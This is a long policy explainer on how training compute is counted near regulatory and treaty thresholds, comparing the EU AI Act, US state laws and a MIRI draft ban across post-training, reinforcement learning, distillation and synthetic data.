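# Disputes over counting training compute near a treaty threshold

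## What is training compute, and why would a treaty limit it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations computers perform to produce an AI model. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York use it to identify the most powerful models and impose extra duties on their developers. Some proposed treaties would go further and ban any training run above a fixed number of operations, though no such treaty is in force.

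Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a format that allows for fractions. FLOP, the total number of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

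Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, sixteen of them, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to perform 10^22 operations (a one followed by 22 zeros) and two years to perform 10^24. Real training runs never keep chips at their peak, and at half the peak speed, 10^24 operations would take four years. Under a limit written in FLOP, a slow run on a few chips counts the same as a fast run on thousands if both perform the same number of operations.

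### Where the operations go

A modern language model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights. At each step, the software runs a batch of text through the model to predict what comes next, which is called the forward pass. It then compares the predictions with the real text and works backwards through the model to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error. This backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and moves on to the next batch.

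When a finished model answers a user, it runs only forward passes. Engineers call this inference. Much inference now also happens as part of training. Developers use existing models to write text for new ones to learn from (synthetic data), and a model that learns by trial and error must produce attempts before anyone can score them.

Development starts with data preparation, in which developers collect, filter and increasingly generate text. The next stage is pre-training, a long run on broad data that gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training covers all later training, including fine-tuning on narrower datasets and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well on a task. Developers then release the model, and many keep updating it afterwards.

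Pre-training has traditionally taken most of the compute, but Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) report that this is changing in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, a shift the researchers say they would probably not have foreseen a year earlier. Published estimates of "training compute" have tended to cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for what the term includes.

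### Why drafters count operations

Most people who propose compute limits would rather limit what a model can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research organisation that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development, explains the difficulty in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Drafters therefore need a quantity they can limit in advance.

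Compute meets the need for a limit that developers can check before training, because large runs take planning. A developer has to reserve chips and choose the size of the model and its dataset before starting, and it can calculate the total compute from either the chip reservation or the two sizes. Erben and colleagues estimate that a company would know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that the model will pass a given threshold. Crossing a compute threshold by accident is much harder than crossing a capability threshold by accident, because it would mean spending a million dollars' worth of chip time unintentionally.

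Outsiders can also check, at least in principle, how much compute a training run used. Frontier training requires thousands of specialised chips that few companies make, in buildings that draw a lot of power. Cloud providers hold records of the workloads they host, and outsiders can use these to estimate a run's size without access to the model or its data. Because training at this scale is expensive, regulators can set a high threshold that does not affect universities or small firms.

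Another reason to limit training compute is its link with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used in pre-training and the model's error in predicting text. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs achieved lower error. Practical skills improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance jumped only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The link also changes over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. MIRI cites one estimate that this requirement falls by about a factor of three each year, a trend that critics of compute thresholds emphasize.

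For these reasons, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold to pick out models for closer examination. Existing laws use thresholds this way. A treaty ban would rely more heavily on the threshold, because crossing it would itself be the offence.

### The 2025 draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI published the text of such a ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It sets out fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, and they describe their numbers as best guesses. The draft is still a useful example because its terms are specific enough to dispute.

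The treaty prohibits training runs above a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP fall into what may be called a declaration band, where a state must report each run in advance and can proceed only with approval and under monitoring. Smaller runs are not subject to oversight. A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training and is aimed mainly at older models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. A treaty could not recall those weights, but it could forbid anyone to improve the models substantially.

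Before a run in the declaration band starts, the state hands over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing. An expert organ, the Coalition Technical Body, may then ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and may order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also authorise exceptions, some above the limit, for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. An Executive Council sits above the technical body. At first, its only members are the United States and China, each with a veto. The technical body's head can change the thresholds at once if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

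The limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times what the draft would allow. MIRI estimates that a training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. Many organisations could afford that, so a treaty body might face a fair number of runs close to the limit.

Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of vaguer language. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But MIRI's own explanation of the thresholds acknowledges that FLOP accounting still has technical ambiguities and needs a more precise definition.

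The draft does resolve one of them. Chips can calculate with numbers of different lengths, and operations on shorter numbers take less work, so a developer might want to count an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one. Article II prevents this by setting the count at either the 16-bit equivalent or the plain number of operations, whichever is higher.

### Laws with compute thresholds

What little practical experience there is with compute thresholds comes from domestic law. The first threshold in force was in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on returning to office. The EU's AI Act now has the longest record. Its Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

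In the United States the figure is 10^26 operations. This threshold appears in California's SB 53, as described in Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and in the amended text of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both laws count integer as well as floating-point operations. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026, and that the act will not take effect until January 1, 2027.

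| Instrument | Line | What the count includes | Effect of crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | All activities meant to enhance the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties apply since August 2025 |
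| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Same as California | Similar to California, with civil penalties for failures to publish or report | Applies from January 2027 |
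| MIRI draft agreement | 10^24 FLOP | Any process that optimises the model's parameters | Prohibition | Proposal only |

Illinois joined the two states in July 2026 with a law that follows their model, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). The state laws may not last in their present form, because a draft bill in the US Senate would override them, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

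### Two kinds of dispute

The third column of the table shows how one kind of dispute could arise. Suppose a developer works under a limit of 10^24 FLOP. It uses 3 × 10^23 FLOP to have an older model write training text, then 8 × 10^23 to pre-train a new model on that text. If only the adjustment of the new model's weights counts, as the MIRI draft's definition of a training run suggests, the total is 8 × 10^23 and the run is lawful. Under the EU's wording, which includes synthetic data generation, the total is 1.1 × 10^24 and the run is over the limit. The developer and the inspector may agree on every entry in the logs but disagree about the counting rule, which determines what computation belongs in the total.

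The other kind of dispute is about how much computation took place. Suppose both sides accept that only pre-training counts, and the inspector has to reconstruct the total from the number of chips, their peak speed and the hours they ran. The inspector must also estimate utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. If the developer puts it at 40% and arrives at 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, an inspector who assumes 45% will arrive at 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP. The two sides agree on the treaty's wording, but whether there was a breach depends on a difference of five percentage points in their utilisation figures.

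Disputes over definitions and disputes over measurement call for different remedies. Someone needs the authority to interpret or amend the treaty to settle what "training" means, even when the logs are complete. Finding out how heavily the chips were used takes evidence rather than clearer drafting, although a treaty could specify whose estimate prevails when the evidence is insufficient. In practice the two problems affect each other. A broad counting rule closes loopholes, but it also includes computation that is harder to measure, such as the computation another company's model used to generate text a year earlier on machines no inspector has seen.

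### What crossing the line costs

Under current laws, it matters little whether a model is just above or just below a compute threshold. A European developer that is unsure whether it has passed 10^25 FLOP can notify the Commission anyway, at worst doing some unnecessary compliance work. A model just below the threshold can still be regulated, since the Act lets the authorities classify it as a systemic risk on other grounds. In New York, the heaviest duties fall only on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and they apply when a company fails to publish or report, makes false statements or breaks its own safety framework, not merely because it trained a very large model.

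Under Article II of the MIRI draft, AI development that exceeds the limits without explicit authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", which the article defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, a state has five days to answer an inquiry. If the Executive Council confirms a violation, it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, or call for sanctions. The draft accepts targeted cyber or military action where there is credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence and either other means have failed or there is an emergency.

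It seems unlikely that anyone would go that far over a run that exceeded the limit by 3%. The draft also provides a milder procedure, in which a state that discovers an over-limit run must report and halt it, and may resume it only with the technical body's approval. But Article IV sets no tolerance around 10^24 FLOP, and the presumption about intent does not distinguish a small excess from a large one. It is also unclear how the presumption would apply to a run that inspectors approved at an estimated 9 × 10^23 FLOP but that a later recount puts at 1.1 × 10^24. The inspectors who sign the approval represent the United States and China, but only the technical body can give the authorisation that lifts the presumption.

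A developer in that position must either stop well short of the limit, giving up training it may be entitled to, or rely on a rival power's inspectors to count compute the way it does. It cannot protect itself by filing a form, as it could under EU rules.

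## When does fine-tuning or reinforcement learning take a model over the limit?

Most models go through several training runs, and the developer or other companies may keep updating them for years. A treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP could apply to each run separately (a per-run count) or to all the compute used to train the model over its life (a per-model count). EU and US state laws count the runs together, at least when one developer does all the training. The 2025 draft agreement can be read either way.

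Suppose a developer pre-trains a new model with 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP and then post-trains it with 9 × 10^22. Pre-training stays under the draft's limit of 10^24, and post-training stays under the separate limit of 10^23. Together they come to 1.04 × 10^24, which is 4% over the 10^24 limit if that limit applies to the model's total training compute.

### Two readings of the draft agreement

The wording of the articles supports the per-run count. Article IV applies its two limits to "any training run" and "any post-training run". Scher and colleagues define pre-training as the training run in which a model first learns general patterns, and post-training as "a training run executed after a model's pre-training". The developer has therefore carried out two runs under those definitions, and both are lawful.

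An inspector who wanted to add up the compute from all of a model's training stages would start from the definition of a training run, "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". The list that follows includes pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so one could argue that a model's whole development is a single process. The commentary supports this argument, since it describes the thresholds in terms of "the total operations used to train an AI" and uses whole-model figures when it compares them with existing models, such as 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1.

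A simple per-model count fails for older models, though. Under Article II, any training of a model created before the agreement is post-training. Dozens of those models have already used more than 10^24 FLOP, so counting their lifetime totals would outlaw any further training of them and make the 10^23 FLOP allowance pointless. A per-model treaty would have to start the count for older models at zero on the day it entered into force.

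It is also unclear whether the 10^23 limit covers new models. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that they intend it for models that predate the agreement, but Article II mentions those models only as an example. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a study from a MIRI fellowship, describes the limit without this restriction, as does another version of the draft on the website If Anyone Builds It.

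The table compares the literal wording of the articles to a per-model rule that follows the commentary. Under that rule, a new model can use up to 10^24 FLOP over its life, and an older model can use up to 10^23 FLOP from the day the agreement takes effect.

| Training, in FLOP | Per-run count | Per-model count |
|---|---|---|
| New model: 9.5 × 10^23 pre-training, 9 × 10^22 post-training | Allowed | Banned: total is 1.04 × 10^24 |
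| New model: 8 × 10^23 pre-training, 1.6 × 10^23 post-training | Banned: post-training exceeds 10^23 | Allowed: total is 9.6 × 10^23 |
| Older model that used 5 × 10^23, plus one run of 2 × 10^23 | Banned | Banned |
| Older model that used 3 × 10^24, plus two runs of 9 × 10^22 | Allowed | Banned: 1.8 × 10^23 since the agreement |

Neither count is always stricter. The third case is odd under both counts, since a developer could lawfully use the same 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train a new model from scratch.

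The per-run count also gives developers a reason to exploit the boundary between the stages. The draft treats reinforcement learning as pre-training if it comes before any adaptation to a particular task or domain, so a developer could move reinforcement learning earlier and use an allowance ten times larger. Researchers are already experimenting with training that has no clear boundary. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), for example, compares a unified procedure with the usual sequence of stages.

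### Why reinforcement learning is harder to count

The compute used in fine-tuning is fairly easy to count. The developer supplies the text, which the software splits into tokens (words or parts of words). Training on one token takes about six operations per weight, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The total is therefore about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens.

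Some developers save memory by freezing the model and training a small set of added weights. Counting only those weights would understate the compute, because the text still has to pass through the whole model. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) assumes that an update still takes about 85% of the usual compute even when very few weights are added.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training material. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop. The model receives a batch of tasks and generates several attempts at each. A checking program or another model scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to favour the ones that scored well. The adjusted model then attempts the next batch. Old attempts soon become outdated because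 the model keeps changing, so it has to keep generating new ones.

Generating an attempt requires only forward passes, so *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* counts eight operations per weight for each token in reinforcement learning, two to generate it and six to train on it. Generation is therefore a quarter of the total if the developer trains once on every attempt.

Many developers discard some of the model's attempts, which raises generation's share of the compute. If a model with 100 billion weights generates 400 billion tokens and the developer keeps 100 billion for training, generation takes 8 × 10^22 FLOP and training takes 6 × 10^22. The run is under the draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP if only weight updates count. If generation counts too, the total is 1.4 × 10^23 and the draft would prohibit the run.

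Some attempts have no effect on the model's weights. In one common method, the software compares each attempt with others at the same task. If all of them succeed or all of them fail, the software makes no update, although, as Gholipour and colleagues point out, the group has used its full generation budget. A developer could argue that this computation never "optimized" anything. Under the better reading of the draft, it probably counts, because the definition of a training run names reinforcement learning and self-play as whole processes and neither can work without generating attempts, but a sentence in an annex could settle the matter.

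The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The same reasoning would cover discarded attempts in reinforcement learning, but the Commission does not mention them.

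The Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model, the separate model that scores attempts. It gives no explicit rule for the compute used to run one, which can be large. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* gives a formula in which a reward model as big as the model being trained doubles the forward-pass compute for each generated token.

Chip time is a poor guide to any of these quantities. Gholipour and colleagues report that generating text takes between 49% and more than 90% of the time in a training step, and *History Rhymes* (2025) reports more than 95% when answers can run to 32,000 tokens or more. But chips do much less arithmetic per second during generation, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. Chips that finish early also sit idle until the others finish. In one step that *History Rhymes* examined, the first chip to finish was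 idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

The research group Epoch AI assumes hardware utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and fine-tuning, but only 5–20% for reinforcement learning. An inspector who applied a pre-training figure of 25% to a reinforcement learning run that achieved 10% would count 2.5 times as many operations as the run performed.

### How much compute goes into post-training

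These disputes did not matter much when post-training used little compute. Pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. The reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 probably still took less than 10% of the pre-training compute of GPT-4o, its likely base. But compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, according to the article, reasoning training could soon make up most of the total.

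At least one company has since reached that point. In March 2026 Cursor, a San Francisco coding-tool company, released Composer 2, a model built on Kimi K2.5 from the Beijing company Moonshot. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports a Cursor executive's statement that only about a quarter of the compute came from the base model. The newsletter Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own share at 85% for Composer 2.5, released two months later on the same base. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot described Cursor's work on the first version as "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training", so not all of it was reinforcement learning.

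Small experiments also suggest that the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rises with the budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) looked for the most effective way to split a fixed amount of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. That model is thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and the result was less clear when measured by whether at least one of sixteen answers was right. The experiment fits what large developers have been doing, but it is weak evidence about how they should split their compute.

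The draft's limits reflect the older pattern. If the 10^23 FLOP limit applies, a developer that pre-trains a new model with close to 10^24 FLOP can use only about a tenth as much on any one post-training run. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pre-training. That would be roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the draft's post-training limit.

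### When another company does the training

The EU treats a model's original provider differently from everyone else. The Commission regards a model as having a single lifecycle that starts with the large pre-training run. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that all later training by the original provider belongs to that lifecycle and never creates a new model. A provider whose first estimate falls below 10^25 FLOP must keep tracking its total compute, and the Commission expects this even after release. That goes beyond the Act's recital, which describes the cumulative total in terms of work done "prior to deployment".

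In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cut-off is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Cursor's training of Composer 2 used about three times the base model's training compute, or about nine times the EU's cut-off.

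An earlier version of the guidance had a fixed cut-off of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*. The Commission says it switched to a proportion because larger models take more compute to train. Fine-tuning on the same text takes ten times the compute if the model has ten times as many weights, so a fixed cut-off would cover minor changes to large models but exclude major changes to small ones.

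Measuring post-training as a proportion of the original compute leaves a gap. Scaled up tenfold, the opening example has 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 9 × 10^23 of post-training. If one company does both, the total is 1.04 × 10^25 and the model is presumed to pose systemic risk. If a second company does the post-training independently, it uses less than a tenth of the original compute, so it does not become a provider, and the first company remains below the threshold. Unless the Commission designates the model on other grounds, the systemic-risk duties then do not apply, even though the weights are the same.

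Reinforcement learning complicates the one-third test too. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". A modifier might spend 25% of the original compute on updates and another 25% on generating attempts for the model to learn from. Counting only the updates puts the modifier at 25%, below the cut-off, while including the attempts raises the total to 50%, well above it.

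California and New York have no one-third test. Their laws add the compute used for later material modifications to that of the original run, so they cover a developer who crosses the threshold in stages, though whether a minor update counts as "material" is open to dispute.

### The fine-tuning loophole

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how a developer could avoid a compute threshold by training a model to just below it, then continuing on general-purpose data and calling the extra work fine-tuning. President Biden's executive order did not specify whether that extra work counted. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted fine-tuning of 3 × 10^25 operations or more, but apparently only if the starting model had already passed 10^26. On that reading, a developer could have gone from 9 × 10^25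 operations to nearly twice that without being covered by the bill.

Pistillo and Villalobos oppose counting all fine-tuning. It typically uses less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. They propose ignoring fine-tuning until it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate", and counting it towards the threshold after that. They would also have developers report when they pass 15%.

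The 15% figure comes from a scaling law. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model's prediction error varies randomly by about 1%, so they can be confident that a 2% improvement is real. In the scaling law they use, error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Cutting error by 2% therefore takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

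This calculation works when a developer disguises ordinary pre-training as fine-tuning, but it works badly for reasoning training, which improves some skills far more per operation than pre-training does. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%, partly because o1 also spends longer on each answer. Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training fell below the 15% cut-off.

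Under a treaty ban, the proposal would also allow some models above the stated limit. In the opening example, post-training is 9.5% of pre-training, so it would not count, and the model would be lawful despite using 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP in total. A developer that pre-trained up to the limit could reach almost 1.15 × 10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos designed their rule for laws that impose reporting duties, where an excess of that size does little harm. A treaty could set a lower limit to compensate, but counting all training compute would be simpler.

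### Many small updates

Adding up fine-tuning compute "in the aggregate" is harder when a model changes hands than when one developer keeps all the records. The Commission's guidelines contain no rule for adding together modifications by successive companies. If three companies in turn each add 30% to the compute already used to train the model, none crosses the one-third line, yet the total is more than twice the original compute.

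The draft agreement has the same problem if each run is counted separately. For larger updates, inspectors could refuse to approve a tenth post-training run on the same model. But a hundred updates of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, each just below the declaration band, would add 9 × 10^23 FLOP to a model, and none would have to be declared.

The draft's limit on chips slows this down. The largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities is sixteen H100s or their equivalent, which would need most of a week for each update even at peak speed. Each update starts from the weights the last one produced, so they can't run in parallel, and the whole series would take nearly two years. Inside a monitored facility, 1,600 H100s could finish the series in about a week. Inspectors there might notice the pattern in the chips' activity, but each update would be lawful.

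A per-model count would close this route at the price of making every developer answerable for a model's past. If Composer 2 were subject to one, the United States would need China's figure for Kimi K2.5 before it could tell whether an American company had room for another run. A later recount of the base model in Beijing could push that company over the limit with no change in its own logs. When the weights are public, thousands of developers may train separate copies, and each copy needs its own running total. (Combining those copies again raises a further question about how to count merged models.)

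The draft lets the technical body request further documents about a declared run, so it could ask which weights the run starts from and how much compute went into them. To catch small updates, the treaty would need to apply the 10^22 reporting threshold to the total compute used to train a model since its last declaration, instead of to each run.

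## Does the compute behind a teacher model or synthetic data count?

Even a count of all the training a model has received leaves out the compute used for other models that helped train it. In distillation, developers train a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Developers also often use models to write training text, called synthetic data. If a treaty ignores the teacher's compute, a developer can use a great deal of computation to produce a model that officially counts as small. If the treaty includes it and the teacher belongs to a competitor, the developer may have to report a figure that only the competitor knows.

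### Three costs

In the classic form of distillation, the developer runs ordinary text through an already trained teacher model. At each point in the text, the teacher calculates a probability for every token that could come next. After "she poured the coffee into the", it might give 50% to "cup", 30% to "mug" and almost nothing to "piano". The student model makes its own predictions for the same text, and the software adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student learns more from each token than it would from the text alone, because the teacher's probabilities, called soft labels, also show which words would have fitted besides the one the writer chose.

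Alternatively, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it as if a person had written it. This doesn't require the teacher's internal probabilities, so the developer can use a model it can access only through a paid interface.

Both methods use compute to train the teacher, run it to produce outputs, and train the student. Epoch AI observes that current policies typically count only the compute used to train the student.

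Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. It then trains a student a tenth of the size on the same text, which takes 6 × 10^23. To supply soft labels, the teacher must process all 10 trillion tokens in a forward pass, at two operations per weight for each token, which adds 2 × 10^24. Running the teacher therefore takes more than three times as much compute as training the student. The student's own training is within the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but the total is 2.6 × 10^24 if running the teacher counts, and 8.6 × 10^24 if training the teacher counts too.

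Generating synthetic text usually takes less compute, because the teacher writes only part of the training data. The same teacher would use 5 × 10^23 FLOP to write 2.5 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that generating text for phi-4, a Microsoft model, took about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model, and calls this a relatively extreme case.

Some uses of a second model take very little compute. Erben and colleagues calculated the compute for one post-training stage of Tülu 405B, in which the Allen Institute for AI trained the model to favour the better of two answers. Training the model and running a frozen reference copy of it took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the original model's training compute. That figure excludes the compute used by the models that wrote and graded the answers.

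### How much compute a student saves

Distillation matters for a compute limit because a student model can reach a given level of ability with less training than a model that learns without a teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it can cut compute by up to tenfold, but the evidence is mixed. In one comparison they reproduce, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. Orca, a small model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute.

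Pistillo and Villalobos reach the tenfold figure partly by assuming that a student ten times smaller than its teacher needs ten times less compute. But a smaller student doesn't always need less compute, and it may not perform as well as its teacher.

The saving also depends on whether the student has to match the teacher or surpass it. In reinforcement learning, developers can reuse an earlier model to speed up the training of a new one. Pistillo and Villalobos cite savings of 10 to 15 times for matching the earlier model, but only two to five times for surpassing it. The second range is more relevant to a treaty meant to stop new abilities from appearing, since the teacher's abilities already exist.

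### What the rulebooks count

For its 10^25 threshold, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including rejected samples. Its exemptions include the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. They also include the compute used to train the "parent" models in distillation. Since this second exemption covers only the parent's training, the compute used to run a teacher to produce soft labels probably still counts under the Commission's general rule.

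Some readers have understood the Commission differently. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, tells developers of distilled or quantized models to include the compute used to create the original. (A quantized model is a copy with less precisely stored weights.) This advice is probably right for quantized models and for students that start from some of their teacher's weights, because the Commission counts the compute behind any existing weights a model reuses. For students that start from scratch, the advice is hard to reconcile with the exemption. Researchers have also said that the Commission counts teachers' compute, but they cite the consultation announced in the European Commission's *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025) in April, three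 months before the final text.

Erben and colleagues would count less. They count a computation if it updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on that model's current state. They include the compute used to run a frozen teacher for soft labels, and if two models train each other, they include the training of both. But they exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic text, because a developer could train any number of other models on it, just as it could with a human-written dataset. They acknowledge that the AI Act takes a different approach, since its recital lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

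Their distinction between soft labels and text is less firm than it looks. A frozen teacher's probabilities for a fixed text do not depend on the student either, and a developer can store them and reuse them for another student with the same vocabulary. The developer could argue that stored soft labels are a reusable dataset. That argument would remove 2 × 10^24 FLOP from the count in the example above.

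The 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, does not mention distillation or synthetic data, and its principles support conflicting answers. The Forum excludes compute used for discarded versions of a model because information from them is not explicitly included in the final one. By that reasoning, compute used to generate rejected samples would not count, but a teacher's training compute might, since the student absorbs information from the teacher. Yet the Forum also treats models that have never trained together as separate, which would exclude the teacher's compute.

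The compute another model used to write training text months earlier seems to fall outside the MIRI draft's definition of a training run, because writing the text did not optimise the new model's parameters. But if a teacher model runs alongside the student and supplies soft labels at every step, an inspector could reasonably count the teacher's compute as part of the run.

Some researchers would count all three uses of compute but exempt resources that anyone can obtain free. The table applies each approach to the student in the example, first with soft labels and then with 2.5 trillion tokens of private synthetic text. In both cases, the developer's teacher is not free to the public.

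| Approach | Training the teacher | Running the teacher | Total with soft labels | Total with private text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Excluded | Counted, except for public synthetic data | 2.6 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Erben and colleagues | Excluded if the teacher is frozen | Counted for soft labels, not for reusable text | 2.6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^23 |
| MIRI draft | Treated as a separate run | Unclear for soft labels, probably excluded for text | 6 × 10^23 or 2.6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^23 |
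| All three costs | Counted | Counted | 8.6 × 10^24 | 7.1 × 10^24 |

### DeepSeek-V3 and its teacher

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much the choice of rule can matter. It uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its own pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek then post-trained it on roughly 1.5 million examples, some written by an internal version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

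Writing those examples took very little compute. Even if R1 wrote all of them, at an average of 5,000 tokens each, and DeepSeek kept only one attempt in ten, the total would be under 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.2% of the compute used to pre-train V3.

Training the teacher took much more compute. DeepSeek has not published a figure for the internal version, but the released R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Most of that went to pre-training V3's base model, on which DeepSeek built R1. If the internal teacher was built on the same base model, adding its full total to V3's would give more than 7 × 10^24 FLOP and count the base model twice. Counting it once gives about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

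None of these totals would change V3's legal position, because all of them exceed the draft treaty's limit and fall below the EU threshold. For a similar project at a quarter of the scale, legality under the draft would depend on how the base model was counted. The student's pre-training would take about 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and adding the teacher's reinforcement learning would bring the total to about 9.7 × 10^23. Both figures are lawful under the draft. An inspector who counted the shared base twice would get 1.8 × 10^24 and find a serious breach.

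### Can anyone trace synthetic data?

AI companies have objected to counting any of the compute used to generate synthetic text. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that this compute has no direct connection to the data a model finally trains on. According to the submission, a developer is unlikely to use all of a synthetic dataset and cannot feasibly isolate the compute used to generate the parts it does use.

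The Commission's rule largely avoids that problem by counting discarded samples. The developer needs to know how many tokens the teacher model generated and how large that model was, but not which tokens survived the filters. A company running its own model can log both the token count and the model size. The Commission also accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate within 30%.

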